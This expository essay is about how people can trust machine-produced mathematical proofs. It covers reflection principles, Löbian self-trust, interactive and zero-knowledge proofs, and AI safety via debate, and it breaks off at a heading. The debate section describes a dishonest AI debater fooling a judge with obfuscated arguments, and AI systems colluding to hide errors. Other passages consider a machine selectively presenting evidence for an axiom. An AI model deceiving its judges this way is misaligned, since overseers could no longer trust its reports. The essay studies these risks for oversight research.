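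The last column of the table shows the idea of the proof. The symbol ω stands for the first infinite ordinal, and the ordinals continue the whole numbers past infinity: 0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω + 1, …, ω·2, …, ω², …, ω^ω, and further. Changing the base leaves the expression with ω unchanged, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. The sequence from 4 gives ω^ω, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2, then ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1, and so on down, even while the numbers themselves grow. One can prove in set theory that no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so every Goodstein sequence ends, and it can end only at 0.

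All the ordinals in this argument are smaller than ε₀, the first ordinal above ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and all the taller towers. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent, using only weak arithmetic and a principle of induction for the ordinals below ε₀. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that principle. Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem either, and Michael Rathjen later gave a simpler argument. If a program whose loops all have limits set in advance produces a decreasing sequence of ordinals below ε₀, one can slow that sequence down until it becomes a Goodstein sequence. So if all Goodstein sequences end, these sequences do too, which is all that Gentzen's proof requires. A proof of Goodstein's theorem in PA would therefore give PA a proof of its own consistency.

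PA proves the theorem for each starting number separately, since the record of a finished sequence is a proof. But no single proof in PA covers them all.

### What a checked proof in set theory tells her

If Ruth checks a ZFC proof of Goodstein's theorem, she learns that ZFC proves the theorem. That is a fact about finite strings of symbols, and PA can prove this fact too. To conclude that the theorem is true, she also needs the matching instance of the reflection principle for ZFC, namely that if ZFC proves Goodstein's theorem, then the theorem is true. PA cannot prove that instance, because it would then prove Goodstein's theorem, which is unprovable in PA.

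How much Ruth has to believe about ZFC depends on the kind of claim. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number above 2. If ZFC proved the theorem but it were false, ZFC could also prove its negation by checking a counterexample with arithmetic, so ZFC would be inconsistent. The theorem is therefore true if ZFC proves it and is consistent. The same holds for any claim that a program never stops. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, expresses both Fermat's Last Theorem and the four-colour theorem as claims that a program searching for counterexamples never stops. Ruth could regard infinite sets as a fiction and still accept ZFC proofs of these theorems, as long as she believes ZFC is consistent.

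To accept Goodstein's theorem from its ZFC proof, Ruth must believe both that ZFC is consistent and that it never proves that a program stops when it doesn't. If the Goodstein sequence from some number went on for ever, no finite calculation would reveal it, so a consistent ZFC could still wrongly prove that the sequence ends. Some consistent systems do prove false claims of this kind. If PA is consistent, so is PA with the extra axiom ¬Con(PA), yet this system proves that a search for a contradiction in PA eventually succeeds.

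She may not need ZFC, though. Gentzen's principle of induction up to ε₀ is enough, and it is much weaker. She can also start from her trust in PA. For each starting number m, PA can prove that the sequence from m ends. A simple recipe produces these proofs, and PA can show that the recipe always works. So PA proves that it has such a proof for every m. If Ruth believes that whatever PA proves is true, she can conclude that every sequence ends. She presumably believes this already, since she relies on PA. To convince her, a machine would do better to give this argument than the one from set theory.

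### Adding reflection again and again

Once Ruth accepts PA with its reflection principle, she has the same reason to accept a reflection principle for the larger system, and then for the one after that. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel made the related point that a person contradicts herself if she claims to see that certain axioms are correct and that they contain all of mathematics. If she sees that they are correct, she also sees that they are consistent, and their consistency doesn't follow from the axioms.

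Turing studied such sequences of systems in 1939, under the name of ordinal logics. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes a modern version in which T₀ is PA and each later system T_(α+1) is T_α with its reflection principle added. At a stage such as ω, which has no immediate predecessor, the system combines all the earlier ones. Turing proved that if a program never stops, one can set up the stages so that the system at stage ω + 1 proves that it never stops. He conjectured that any true statement of arithmetic could likewise be proved at some stage.

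Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 but proved it for a stronger reflection principle, one that covers all numbers at once:

∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x)).

Ruth used this form to get from PA to Goodstein's theorem. With this form, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof at some stage. Pakhomov and colleagues show that ω + 1 stages are enough for any true claim of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z …", where the remaining condition is simple to check.

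This moves the difficulty into how the stages are described, though it seems to avoid incompleteness. In a simplified version of the trick, let p be a program that never stops, and let T′ be the system that has the axioms of PA and also has 0 = 1 as an axiom if p ever stops. Since p never stops, T′ has exactly the axioms of PA. But anyone can prove from this description that if T′ is consistent, then p never stops. Ruth believes that PA is consistent, but to infer that T′ is consistent, she has to know that T′ is PA, which requires knowing that p never stops.

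Turing and Feferman used more intricate descriptions with the same drawback. In one of their new proofs, Pakhomov and colleagues turn any statement of arithmetic into an ordering of numbers that has no infinite decreasing sequence exactly when the statement is true. Adding reflection along the ordering is safe if there is no such sequence, so to be sure that the stages are safe, a person has to settle the original statement first. According to *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021), Feferman emphasised that such results have limited significance for what we can know. If a machine gave Ruth a proof from stage ω + 1, she could check every line, but she would also need a reason to trust that description of the stages.

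### Reasons for accepting new axioms

A person can also come to accept axioms that don't follow from trusting the ones she already accepts. The philosopher Penelope Maddy's 1988 paper *Believing the Axioms* divides the reasons set theorists give for accepting axioms into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. An intrinsic reason comes from the concept that the axioms describe. For example, if we think of sets as built up in stages that go on as far as possible, we may expect some extremely large infinite sets to exist. An extrinsic reason comes from an axiom's consequences. Gödel argued in 1947 that people could accept an axiom with no intrinsic support because of its consequences, particularly if it gave much simpler proofs of results they could also prove without it.

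For example, ZFC cannot settle the long-standing question of whether every projective set is Lebesgue measurable, which roughly means that it has a well-defined total length. Projective sets are sets of real numbers with fairly simple definitions. In the late 1980s Hugh Woodin, Donald Martin and John Steel proved that the answer is yes if there are enough Woodin cardinals, which are enormous infinite sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes axioms asserting that such sets exist as controversial but plausible to many set theorists. By contrast, it reports no indication either way for the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the whole numbers or all the real numbers.

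A machine could supply extrinsic reasons for accepting an axiom, and people could check part of them. It could prove that the axiom has certain consequences, prove some of those consequences from accepted axioms, and report how long it had searched for a contradiction without finding one. Ruth would still have to judge what this evidence is worth. The machine might choose which consequences to show her, and an inconsistent axiom implies every statement, including all the welcome ones. A false axiom may never lead to a contradiction, as ¬Con(PA) shows. For the continuum hypothesis, consequences in arithmetic cannot help at all, because adding it to ZFC gives exactly the same theorems of arithmetic as adding its negation.

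Intrinsic reasons are harder to check. A machine might analyse the concept of a set in a way no person had thought of, and Ruth might find the analysis convincing. But there is no procedure for deciding whether she should be convinced, and a machine that is good at finding arguments might also make a bad axiom look natural.

### Is there a fixed limit to what people can prove?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines. He claimed that for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement that the machine cannot prove but that we can see to be true. The physicist Roger Penrose defended a version of the argument in 1989 and 1994. He also concluded that consciousness must arise from quantum processes, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*.

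Most philosophers and logicians think the argument fails. The usual objection goes back to Hilary Putnam in 1960. Gödel's theorem shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To do better than F, a person has to see that F is consistent. People may be able to see this for PA, but it is implausible that they could for every system, including ones with millions of unfamiliar axioms. Lucas's argument also requires the person to know exactly what her mathematical beliefs are and that they are consistent. Charlesworth adds that such arguments assume people never make mistakes.

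He offers a theorem without that assumption. If an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about how reliably a piece of software solves halting problems, it can also deduce that it settles a halting problem that the software does not. As with Panigrahy and Sharan's result, a single contrived problem is enough, so the theorem doesn't show whether the agent or the software proves more of the theorems that people want.

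Gödel concluded in 1951 that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", or there are equations in whole numbers for which nobody could ever determine whether a solution exists. He favoured the first alternative because he thought that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer, but he recognised that his theorems did not rule out the second. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018) states the first alternative precisely as the claim that no idealised machine has the same mathematical output as the idealised human mind. Its sequel, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner, 2018), proves Gödel's either-or claim in a formal system for reasoning about truth and absolute provability.

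It is therefore an open question whether human proving ability has a fixed limit, even for idealised mathematicians with unlimited time. If it does, some formal system contains everything these mathematicians could ever prove, but they could not both identify that system as theirs and see that it is correct. Paul Benacerraf argued similarly in 1967 that he might be a Turing machine but be unable to find out which one. If there is no limit, people still have no general method for finding the next correct axiom.

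### Approving proofs in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to artificial agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only after proving in a system T that the action serves its goal. For simplicity, suppose it must prove that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule and also uses T.

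1. Before it builds the successor, the agent must prove in T that everything the successor does will be safe.
2. It doesn't know what the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will take an action b if it has found a proof in T that b is safe.
3. So it needs Prov_T(⌜b is safe⌝) → b is safe, for every action b that the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves to be safe.

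The agent therefore can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even though it relies on the same reasoning itself. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. One remedy is to give the first agent T with its reflection principle, and its successor only T. But then each generation has a weaker system than the one before, and an agent that starts with ten levels of reflection runs out after ten generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff explored several partial solutions but found none fully satisfactory.

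The obstacle arises because the agent has to approve the successor's proofs before seeing them. If the successor hands over a proof in T that b is safe, the first agent can check it and reach the same conclusion in T, without needing a reflection principle. Similarly, Ruth can follow a proof from axioms she accepts to its conclusion, but if she learns only that such a proof exists, she also has to assume that what her axioms prove is true. Most people who accept the axioms would grant this, but it is an extra assumption, separate from trusting the program that checked the proof.

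Later work has mostly relaxed the demand for proof. *Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) describes a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and, in the long run, treats its own later probabilities as reliable. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the procedure never treats its reliability as certain. A designer could also let every part of a system improve except the part that approves changes, but the logic in that part would then be permanently fixed.

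In practice, agents that modify themselves rely on tests. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, discusses recent coding agents that edit their own code and favour the changes that score best on software engineering benchmarks. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, but a benchmark score is much weaker evidence than a proof. The paper reports that an agent's score does not reliably match its potential for further self-improvement.

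## Being convinced by questioning a prover

Ruth could check each proof because she had the whole of it. But some claims may have no proof short enough to hand over, and a prover may want to keep its proof secret. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) proposed another way to convince a verifier. They compared an ordinary proof to one written in a book, and their own kind to one explained in a class where listeners can ask the lecturer questions.

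In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time asks a prover with unlimited computing power randomly chosen questions. The verifier has no reason to trust the prover. The procedure must be sound, which means that a prover has at most a very small chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim, whatever strategy it uses. It must also be complete, which means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier with very high probability.

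The verifier has to trust only her own coin tosses. She needs them because a prover who could predict every question could write out the whole conversation in advance, and that text would be an ordinary certificate. She also has to accept some risk of error. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson report in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that interactive proofs with no chance of accepting a false claim work only for questions in NP, where every "yes" already has a short certificate.

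### Telling two graphs apart

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. To show that they are not, it would have to rule out every relabelling, and a graph with 50 points has about 3 × 10^64. Nobody knows whether there is always a short certificate that two graphs are not isomorphic. However, there is an interactive proof, and each round goes as follows.

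1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is a pair of separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but relabelling leaves the hexagon in one piece and the triangles in two, so the prover always answers correctly. If both graphs were hexagons, the relabelled copy would carry no information about the coin, so even a prover with unlimited computing power would be right only half the time. It would pass 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million. The verifier can also send all 20 graphs at once, as in Goldreich and colleagues' version.

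This is the chance that one particular false claim passes. If a machine submitted a million false claims, about one would pass on average, so a verifier needs more rounds when the prover submits many claims. Sixty rounds take three times the work and reduce the chance to about one in a billion billion.

At the end the verifier has good grounds for believing that the graphs differ, but she has seen only a list of answers, each either "first" or "second", and she can't learn from them how the graphs differ.

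The method fails if the prover can see the coin. But Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser showed that one can replace any interactive proof with another that has two extra messages and lets the verifier toss her coins openly. Even then, the prover must not have access to the result of a toss until it has given its earlier answers.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol uses open coin tosses to verify a long addition. Let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + 1, and suppose the prover claims that the values of g add up to 9 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 1, 1, 3 and 4, so the verifier could add them herself. With 100 variables, she would have to add 2^100 values. In this example, the protocol works modulo 97, keeping only the remainder after division by 97.

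1. The prover sends 5X + 2, claiming that this is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1). The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for X, gets 2 and 7, and checks that they add up to 9.
2. She draws x = 10 at random from the numbers 0 to 96. Since 5 × 10 + 2 = 52, the prover now has to show that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 52.
3. The prover sends 10Y + 21, claiming that this is g(10, Y). The verifier checks that 21 + 31 = 52.
4. She draws y = 5 and gets 10 × 5 + 21 = 71. She then works out g(10, 5) = 50 + 20 + 1 = 71 for herself and accepts.

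Suppose the prover had claimed that the total was 10. It could not send 5X + 2, which gives 9, so it would have to send something else, such as 6X + 2. Two different straight lines meet at most once, even modulo a prime, and these two meet only at X = 0. Unless the verifier draws 0, the prover has to defend another false claim. With x = 10, it has to defend 62, when the true value is 52. It might send 20Y + 21, which passes the check because 21 + 41 = 62. But at y = 5 this gives 121, which leaves remainder 24, while the verifier calculates 71 and rejects.

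A cheating prover therefore has at most a 1/97 chance of escaping detection in each of two rounds, or 2/97 (about 2%) altogether. Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives the general bound as the sum of the highest power of each variable in g, divided by the prime. The verifier can make this as small as she likes by choosing a larger prime. The prime should also be larger than any possible total, because otherwise she learns only the total's remainder when divided by the prime. With 100 variables, none of them squared, and a prime above 2^100, the bound is below one in 10^28. She checks 100 short expressions and evaluates g once, but an honest prover may have to add up all 2^100 values, which no computer could do.

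The protocol can also verify claims in logic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes A × B, and "not A" becomes 1 − A. The sum counts the ways to make a formula true, so a sum of 0 means the formula can never be true. A prover can use this to convince a verifier that Facebook contains no group of 300 people who are all friends with each other, a claim with no obvious short certificate. The prover could also convince her that a statement has no formal proof of a million symbols or fewer. Gödel wanted his imagined machine to determine this, and the protocol would let a person confirm the answer without repeating the search.

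### What a verifier can confirm by asking questions

In 1990 Adi Shamir determined exactly which claims interactive proofs can establish, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan. The table lists his theorem and three related ones. In each, the verifier's computing time is polynomial in the length of the claim.

| Theorem | Source of the answers | What the verifier can confirm | What the guarantee assumes |
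|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE (1990) | One prover | The answer to any yes-or-no question that a program can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | The prover cannot predict her random choices |
| MIP = NEXP (1991) | Two or more separated provers | Any "yes" that has a certificate of up to exponential length | As above, and the provers cannot communicate |
| PCP theorem (1992) | A written proof in a special format | Any "yes" that has a short certificate, from a fixed number of symbols | The text is fixed before she chooses where to look |
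| MIP* = RE (2020) | Two separated provers who share quantum entanglement | Any "yes" that some procedure would eventually confirm, including that a program stops | As for MIP, and quantum mechanics describes the provers correctly |

All four theorems also assume that the claim can be stated exactly. The verifier ends the sum-check protocol by computing g(10, 5), but she could not do a comparable calculation to check that a medicine is safe.

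A second prover helps because the verifier can compare the two sets of answers, as a detective does with suspects in separate rooms. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. The verifier has a huge graph in which every point has the same number of lines. She knows that either some division of the points into two groups puts at least 90% of the lines between the groups, or no division puts more than 60% there. Two provers claim that a division with at least 90% exists.

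She picks a line at random, then picks one of its ends at random for each prover and asks which group that end belongs to. If she asked both about the same end, their answers must agree, and otherwise they must differ. Honest provers pass at least 95% of the time. If no division does better than 60%, any two provers pass at most 90% of the time, because answers that passed more often would describe a better division. She can tell the two cases apart by repeating the test. She never sees the division, and the work of each test grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

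The PCP theorem (short for "probabilistically checkable proofs") guarantees that one can rewrite any formal proof, making it at most polynomially longer, so that a verifier can check it by reading a fixed number of symbols at random places. She always accepts a correct proof. If the claim has no proof of the permitted length, she rejects at least half the time, whatever the text contains.

Spot checks don't work on proofs in their usual form. Someone who read a thousand random lines of a 17-million-line proof, like the one announced for the Riemann hypothesis, would have about a 1 in 17,000 chance of finding a single bad line. In the special format, a fault can't be confined to one place. But for a proof of that size, it is simpler to have a computer check every line.

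### Entangled provers and the halting problem

Entanglement is a relation between particles that makes measurements on them agree or disagree in ways that no plan made in advance could reproduce, even when the particles are far apart. It does not let anyone send a message. In a standard example, a verifier sends each of two provers a random bit, and each replies with a bit. The provers win if their replies match, unless both received a 1, in which case their replies must differ. Without entanglement they can win at most 75% of the time. With it they can win about 85% of the time.

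Entanglement can help provers cheat. *Interaction + Entanglement = Efficient Proofs of Halting* (Vidick, 2020) describes a game based on contradictory equations that entangled provers can win every time. A verifier who assumed that keeping the provers apart prevented cheating would wrongly conclude that the equations had a solution. But entanglement also lets provers answer questions about much larger computations, if the verifier can test how they use it.

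Ji and colleagues give a procedure that turns any program into a game for two entangled provers. The provers have a strategy that always wins if the program stops, but no strategy wins more than half the time if it never stops. If the verifier plays 20 times, as with the graphs, the provers have at most about a one in a million chance of convincing the verifier of a false claim that the program stops.

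The construction starts with games in which the verifier runs the program for n steps. In each family of games, a compression procedure then replaces a game that needs 2^n steps of checking with one that needs about n. Roughly, the provers use their entangled particles to generate the questions they would have received, and the verifier tests whether they did so honestly. Repeating the compression would cover longer and longer runs of the program. Ji and colleagues get the effect of repeating it without limit by defining a game that refers to its own compressed version.

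The verifier could also confirm that the program stops by running it, and as Fortnow notes in *Favorite Theorems* (2024), the prover would then only have to tell her how many steps it takes. But according to *Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020), the time she needs to confirm this by questioning depends on the length of the input, not on how long the program runs. She could confirm that a program counts to 10^100 and stops without running it or reading a proof by induction.

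The game can only confirm that a program stops, so it does not solve the halting problem. If the provers lose, the program may run for ever, or they may have played badly or had too little entanglement. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) overstates the result when it describes provers who can convince a verifier "whether or not" a machine halts. No similar game can work for every program that never stops. If one did, a computer could search for winning strategies in both games at once, and one search would eventually succeed and show whether the program stops.

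Nobody could play these games in practice either. No computable function of the program's length limits how much entanglement the provers need, because a search up to that limit would decide whether the program halts. The length of proofs has no computable limit for the same reason. Aaronson, in *John Wright joins UT Austin*, asks readers to imagine provers who need so many entangled quantum bits that the number is written as a stack of exponentials. The provers also have to carry out the long computation that the verifier avoids.

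The verifier also needs a reason to believe the soundness theorem. For sum-check, she can see for herself that two different lines meet at most once, but the proof that MIP* = RE is over 200 pages long. When Communications of the ACM printed a summary, *MIP∗= RE* (2021), its editors noted that the paper was still under review. The theorem also depends on how one defines separated provers mathematically. Ji and colleagues construct a game that provers can win with probability at most 1/2 under the usual definition, but with probability 1 under a looser one.

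### Succinct arguments

To use the PCP theorem, the verifier needs to know that the prover fixed its text before hearing her questions. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to ensure this without the prover sending her the text. His method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Nobody knows a feasible way to find two files that produce the same string.

1. The prover rewrites its proof in the special format and sends a hash of the text.
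2. The verifier picks a few places at random and asks for the symbols there.
3. The prover sends them, with some further hashes that link them to the one it sent at the start.

Silvio Micali then removed the need for a conversation by using a hash of the prover's messages to choose the places to check. The result is a short file that anyone can check, which cryptographers call a succinct non-interactive argument. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces the development of these methods from the first interactive proofs.

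Cryptographers call a succinct argument an "argument" rather than a "proof" because it is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Files that the verifier would accept for false claims do exist, but finding one should take an infeasible amount of computation. This assumption is harder to trust when the prover is a machine that may be better at mathematics than the people who designed the hash function. If P = NP, the assumption is false in principle, but the graph and sum-check protocols would still be sound.

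Replacing the verifier's questions with ones generated by a hash function adds another risk. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that, for one standard design and any hash function, they could build a program about which the system would accept a false claim. The program computes the hash itself, so it can predict the questions.

### Proofs that reveal nothing

Goldwasser and colleagues also asked how much a verifier must learn from a proof beyond the fact that the claim is true. A proof that reveals nothing more is called a zero-knowledge proof. According to lecture notes from MIT, the researchers introduced interaction because a classical proof always reveals something more.

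For example, a prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic without revealing the relabelling that turns one into the other. In each round, the prover relabels one of the graphs at random and sends the result, H. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs and asks how to relabel it to get H. An honest prover can answer for either graph, but answers for only one per H. If the graphs are not isomorphic, H is a relabelling of at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time.

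The verifier learns nothing else because she could have written the conversation herself. She would choose the question first, make H by relabelling the graph it asks about, and then write the messages in the usual order. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a similar method works even if she chooses her questions dishonestly. They also show that, if secure encryption is possible, every claim in NP has a zero-knowledge proof.

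This applies to theorems because whether a statement has a formal proof of a given length is a question in NP. *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (Blum, 1986) discusses how provers can give highly convincing evidence that a theorem is true and that they know a proof, without revealing anything about the proof. A company could in principle show that it had a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis without revealing it. Others would have good reason to believe the theorem but would be no closer to knowing why it was true.

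### Convincing a third person

Suppose the verifier is convinced and shows a friend, Tom, the record of her conversation with the prover. For the isomorphism protocol, the record gives Tom no evidence, because she could have made it up. The same is true of the protocol that tells graphs apart, because she knew the right answers all along. In the sum-check example, the prover could pass the checks with the false total of 10 if the verifier drew x = 0. A record with x = 0 should therefore convince Tom only if he trusts that she drew x at random and was not working with the prover.

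To remedy this, Tom could question the prover himself, if it is still available. For protocols with open coin tosses, the prover and verifier could also use a public source of random numbers that neither controls, such as a lottery drawn after each of the prover's messages. A succinct non-interactive argument convinces anyone who receives the file, but only if they accept the assumptions about the hash function. Tom can check Cole's two factors or a formal proof without any of these measures.

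Even the verifier may be less certain than the calculated chance of error implies. In the comments on *Death of proof greatly exaggerated*, a 2019 post by Aaronson, a reader suggested that mathematicians should accept a random test whose chance of error is 10^−200, since they are much more likely to have accepted a faulty ordinary proof. Aaronson replied that the chance of a bad random-number generator would be far greater than 10^−200. He also wrote that zero-knowledge and interactive proofs had found uses in cryptography but not in mathematical research.

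Mathematicians have occasionally relied on random tests of a simpler kind. In the same discussion, the physicist Daniel Gottesman described a bound on how much error a quantum computer can tolerate. The bound depends on how many sets of faults have a certain property. Some designs had too many sets to count, so the researchers estimated the number from a random sample.

### Models trained to prove their answers

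A high benchmark score shows that an AI model is usually right, but not whether a particular answer is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed training a model to convince a fixed verifier of each answer it gives.

One test case was the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 252 and 198 it is 18, and the model can add that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The verifier checks that the equation holds and that 18 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 18 and cannot be larger than 18.

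Training affects how often the model produces a proof that the verifier accepts, but soundness depends only on the verifier. If the model is badly trained or even hostile, its wrong answers still fail the check. The approach works only for questions that already have a sound verifier.

### Debate between two AI systems

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method for questions that have no such verifier. Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Each system is trying to win, so it has a reason to point out the other's mistakes.

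Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total. She says there are 15 up to 50, which is right, and 11 from 51 to 100, which is one too many. Bob challenges the second figure and she splits it again. After about seven rounds, Alice has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge sees that 91 = 7 × 13, and Bob wins. The judge has checked a few additions and one number, instead of all 100 numbers.

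Irving and colleagues prove that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom a debate with a polynomial number of steps gives the right answer if both sides play as well as possible. Alice can win such a debate if she has a first statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a second statement, and so on, until the judge checks the result and finds for her. Every question in PSPACE can be written as a question about whether Alice can win a debate like this.

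Their theorem treats the judge as an algorithm that always decides the final point correctly. People sometimes decide wrongly, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. Their case for debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they say is an empirical matter. In their first experiment, the judge was an image classifier that received only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and letting two systems compete to choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Debate also needs an opponent who is able and willing to object, because the judge may never hear about an error that both systems miss or cooperate to hide.

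*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that if debate can settle a question n symbols long, the judge can decide it by looking at only about log n places in the debate. For a million symbols, log n is about 20, though the theorem allows a constant multiple of this. The theorem does not limit how much work the debaters have to do.

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater might need far more computing power than anyone has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, addresses this problem. In its protocols, one system sets out a computation, which may include appeals to human judgement, and the other challenges a step as wrong. If the computation has a polynomial number of steps, the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent does exponentially more. The judge has to settle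 only a small number of steps. When human judgements are partly random, the protocol also requires that small changes in them have little effect on the answer.

Some arguments have too many steps for anyone to search. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this with arguments they called obfuscated. Suppose Alice says that a certain 600-digit number is prime because no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Like Lucas with 2^67 − 1, Bob can show by a quick test that the number is not prime, but he can't find a factor. Alice splits the range in half and says that neither half contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but Bob doesn't know which. If he guesses at every split, he will almost certainly end up at a number that doesn't divide hers, and lose.

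In this case the judge could let Bob present his own test instead. But for other questions, Bob may have good reason to think a long argument is wrong without having a short way to show it. If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob fails to find the flaw, false claims will get through, but if the judge sides with Bob, Alice will lose even when her long argument is correct.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover must then pick one estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, Bob can say that each half of the range has about an even chance of containing no divisor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is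 either, so she can't prove him wrong.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, provided that the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. This requirement is reasonable when many independent pieces of evidence support a claim, but it is a poor fit for a long mathematical deduction, where one false step can ruin the whole argument. If a deduction has 1,000 independent steps and the estimator gives each a probability of 99.9%, the chance that they are all correct is about 37%. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but when a long proof is written in ordinary mathematical language, somebody still has to find any bad step.

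## How well people detect errors in proofs they could not have written

The theorems about interactive proofs and debate assume a verifier who always judges the last step correctly. Actual readers get tired, skim steps that look routine and trust citations they have not looked up. They can also be convinced by an invalid argument without verifying it. A reader's confidence is good evidence that a proof is correct only if readers are much less confident in wrong proofs than in right ones, which researchers can measure.

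### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the proportion filled by oranges stacked in a pyramid. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, completed with his student Samuel Ferguson. It had some 250 pages of text and, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), three major pieces of computer code.

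1. If some packing were denser, it would contain a cluster of balls around a central one that breaks a certain inequality.
2. Every such cluster corresponds to a graph of a restricted kind, and a computer lists all of these graphs.
3. For each graph, the computer shows that no real arrangement of balls meets all the conditions, so the cluster cannot exist.

The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees to review a proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, they reported that they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not certify it and had no energy left to continue. According to the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees checked many specific assertions in detail, found them "essentially correct in every case", and came away strongly convinced that the approach was right.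 The full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

The 99% figure described how sure the referees felt, and nobody knows how often referees who feel that sure are right. In effect they had made spot checks, which can miss a single bad step. The original proof did contain an error, in what Hales calls the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. Hales and his collaborators later corrected it, and the referees were right about the theorem despite the error.

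Hales responded to the review by announcing in January 2003 that he would produce a formal proof. The project, Flyspeck, finished in August 2014, and its official account, with 22 authors, appeared in a journal in 2017. A computer can check the main statement in about five hours, but that statement assumes the results of some of the calculations, the hardest of which needs about 5,000 hours of processor time. Hales and colleagues corrected hundreds of small errors along the way. Flyspeck gives strong grounds for believing the theorem, but they say they cannot assert that the original proof, which the referees had struggled with, was free of error, because they reorganised the argument to make it easier to formalise.

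### How often refereed mathematics is wrong

No reliable figure seems to exist for how well people detect errors in proofs they could not have written. Experts would have to recheck a random sample of papers line by line to get one, because published corrections include only the errors that somebody found and reported.

An error in a published proof can persist for years. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and it was accepted for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the gap. Around 1990, Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson offered a counterexample. Simpson did not identify the faulty step in their proof, and Voevodsky did not accept that the theorem was false until 2013. The experience was one of the reasons he turned to proof assistants.

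Formalisation also finds errors, but not in a random sample of proofs, because mathematicians choose which results to formalise. In 2024, people preparing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem discovered a faulty proof of a lemma from the 1960s on which a whole area of number theory relied. Specialists soon supplied a correct proof. As with Kepler's conjecture, the result was correct but details of its proof were wrong. This is common with human errors, perhaps because the people involved usually have other reasons to expect the theorem to be true. It is unclear whether errors in machine-written proofs will be as easy to repair.

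### Training models on human approval

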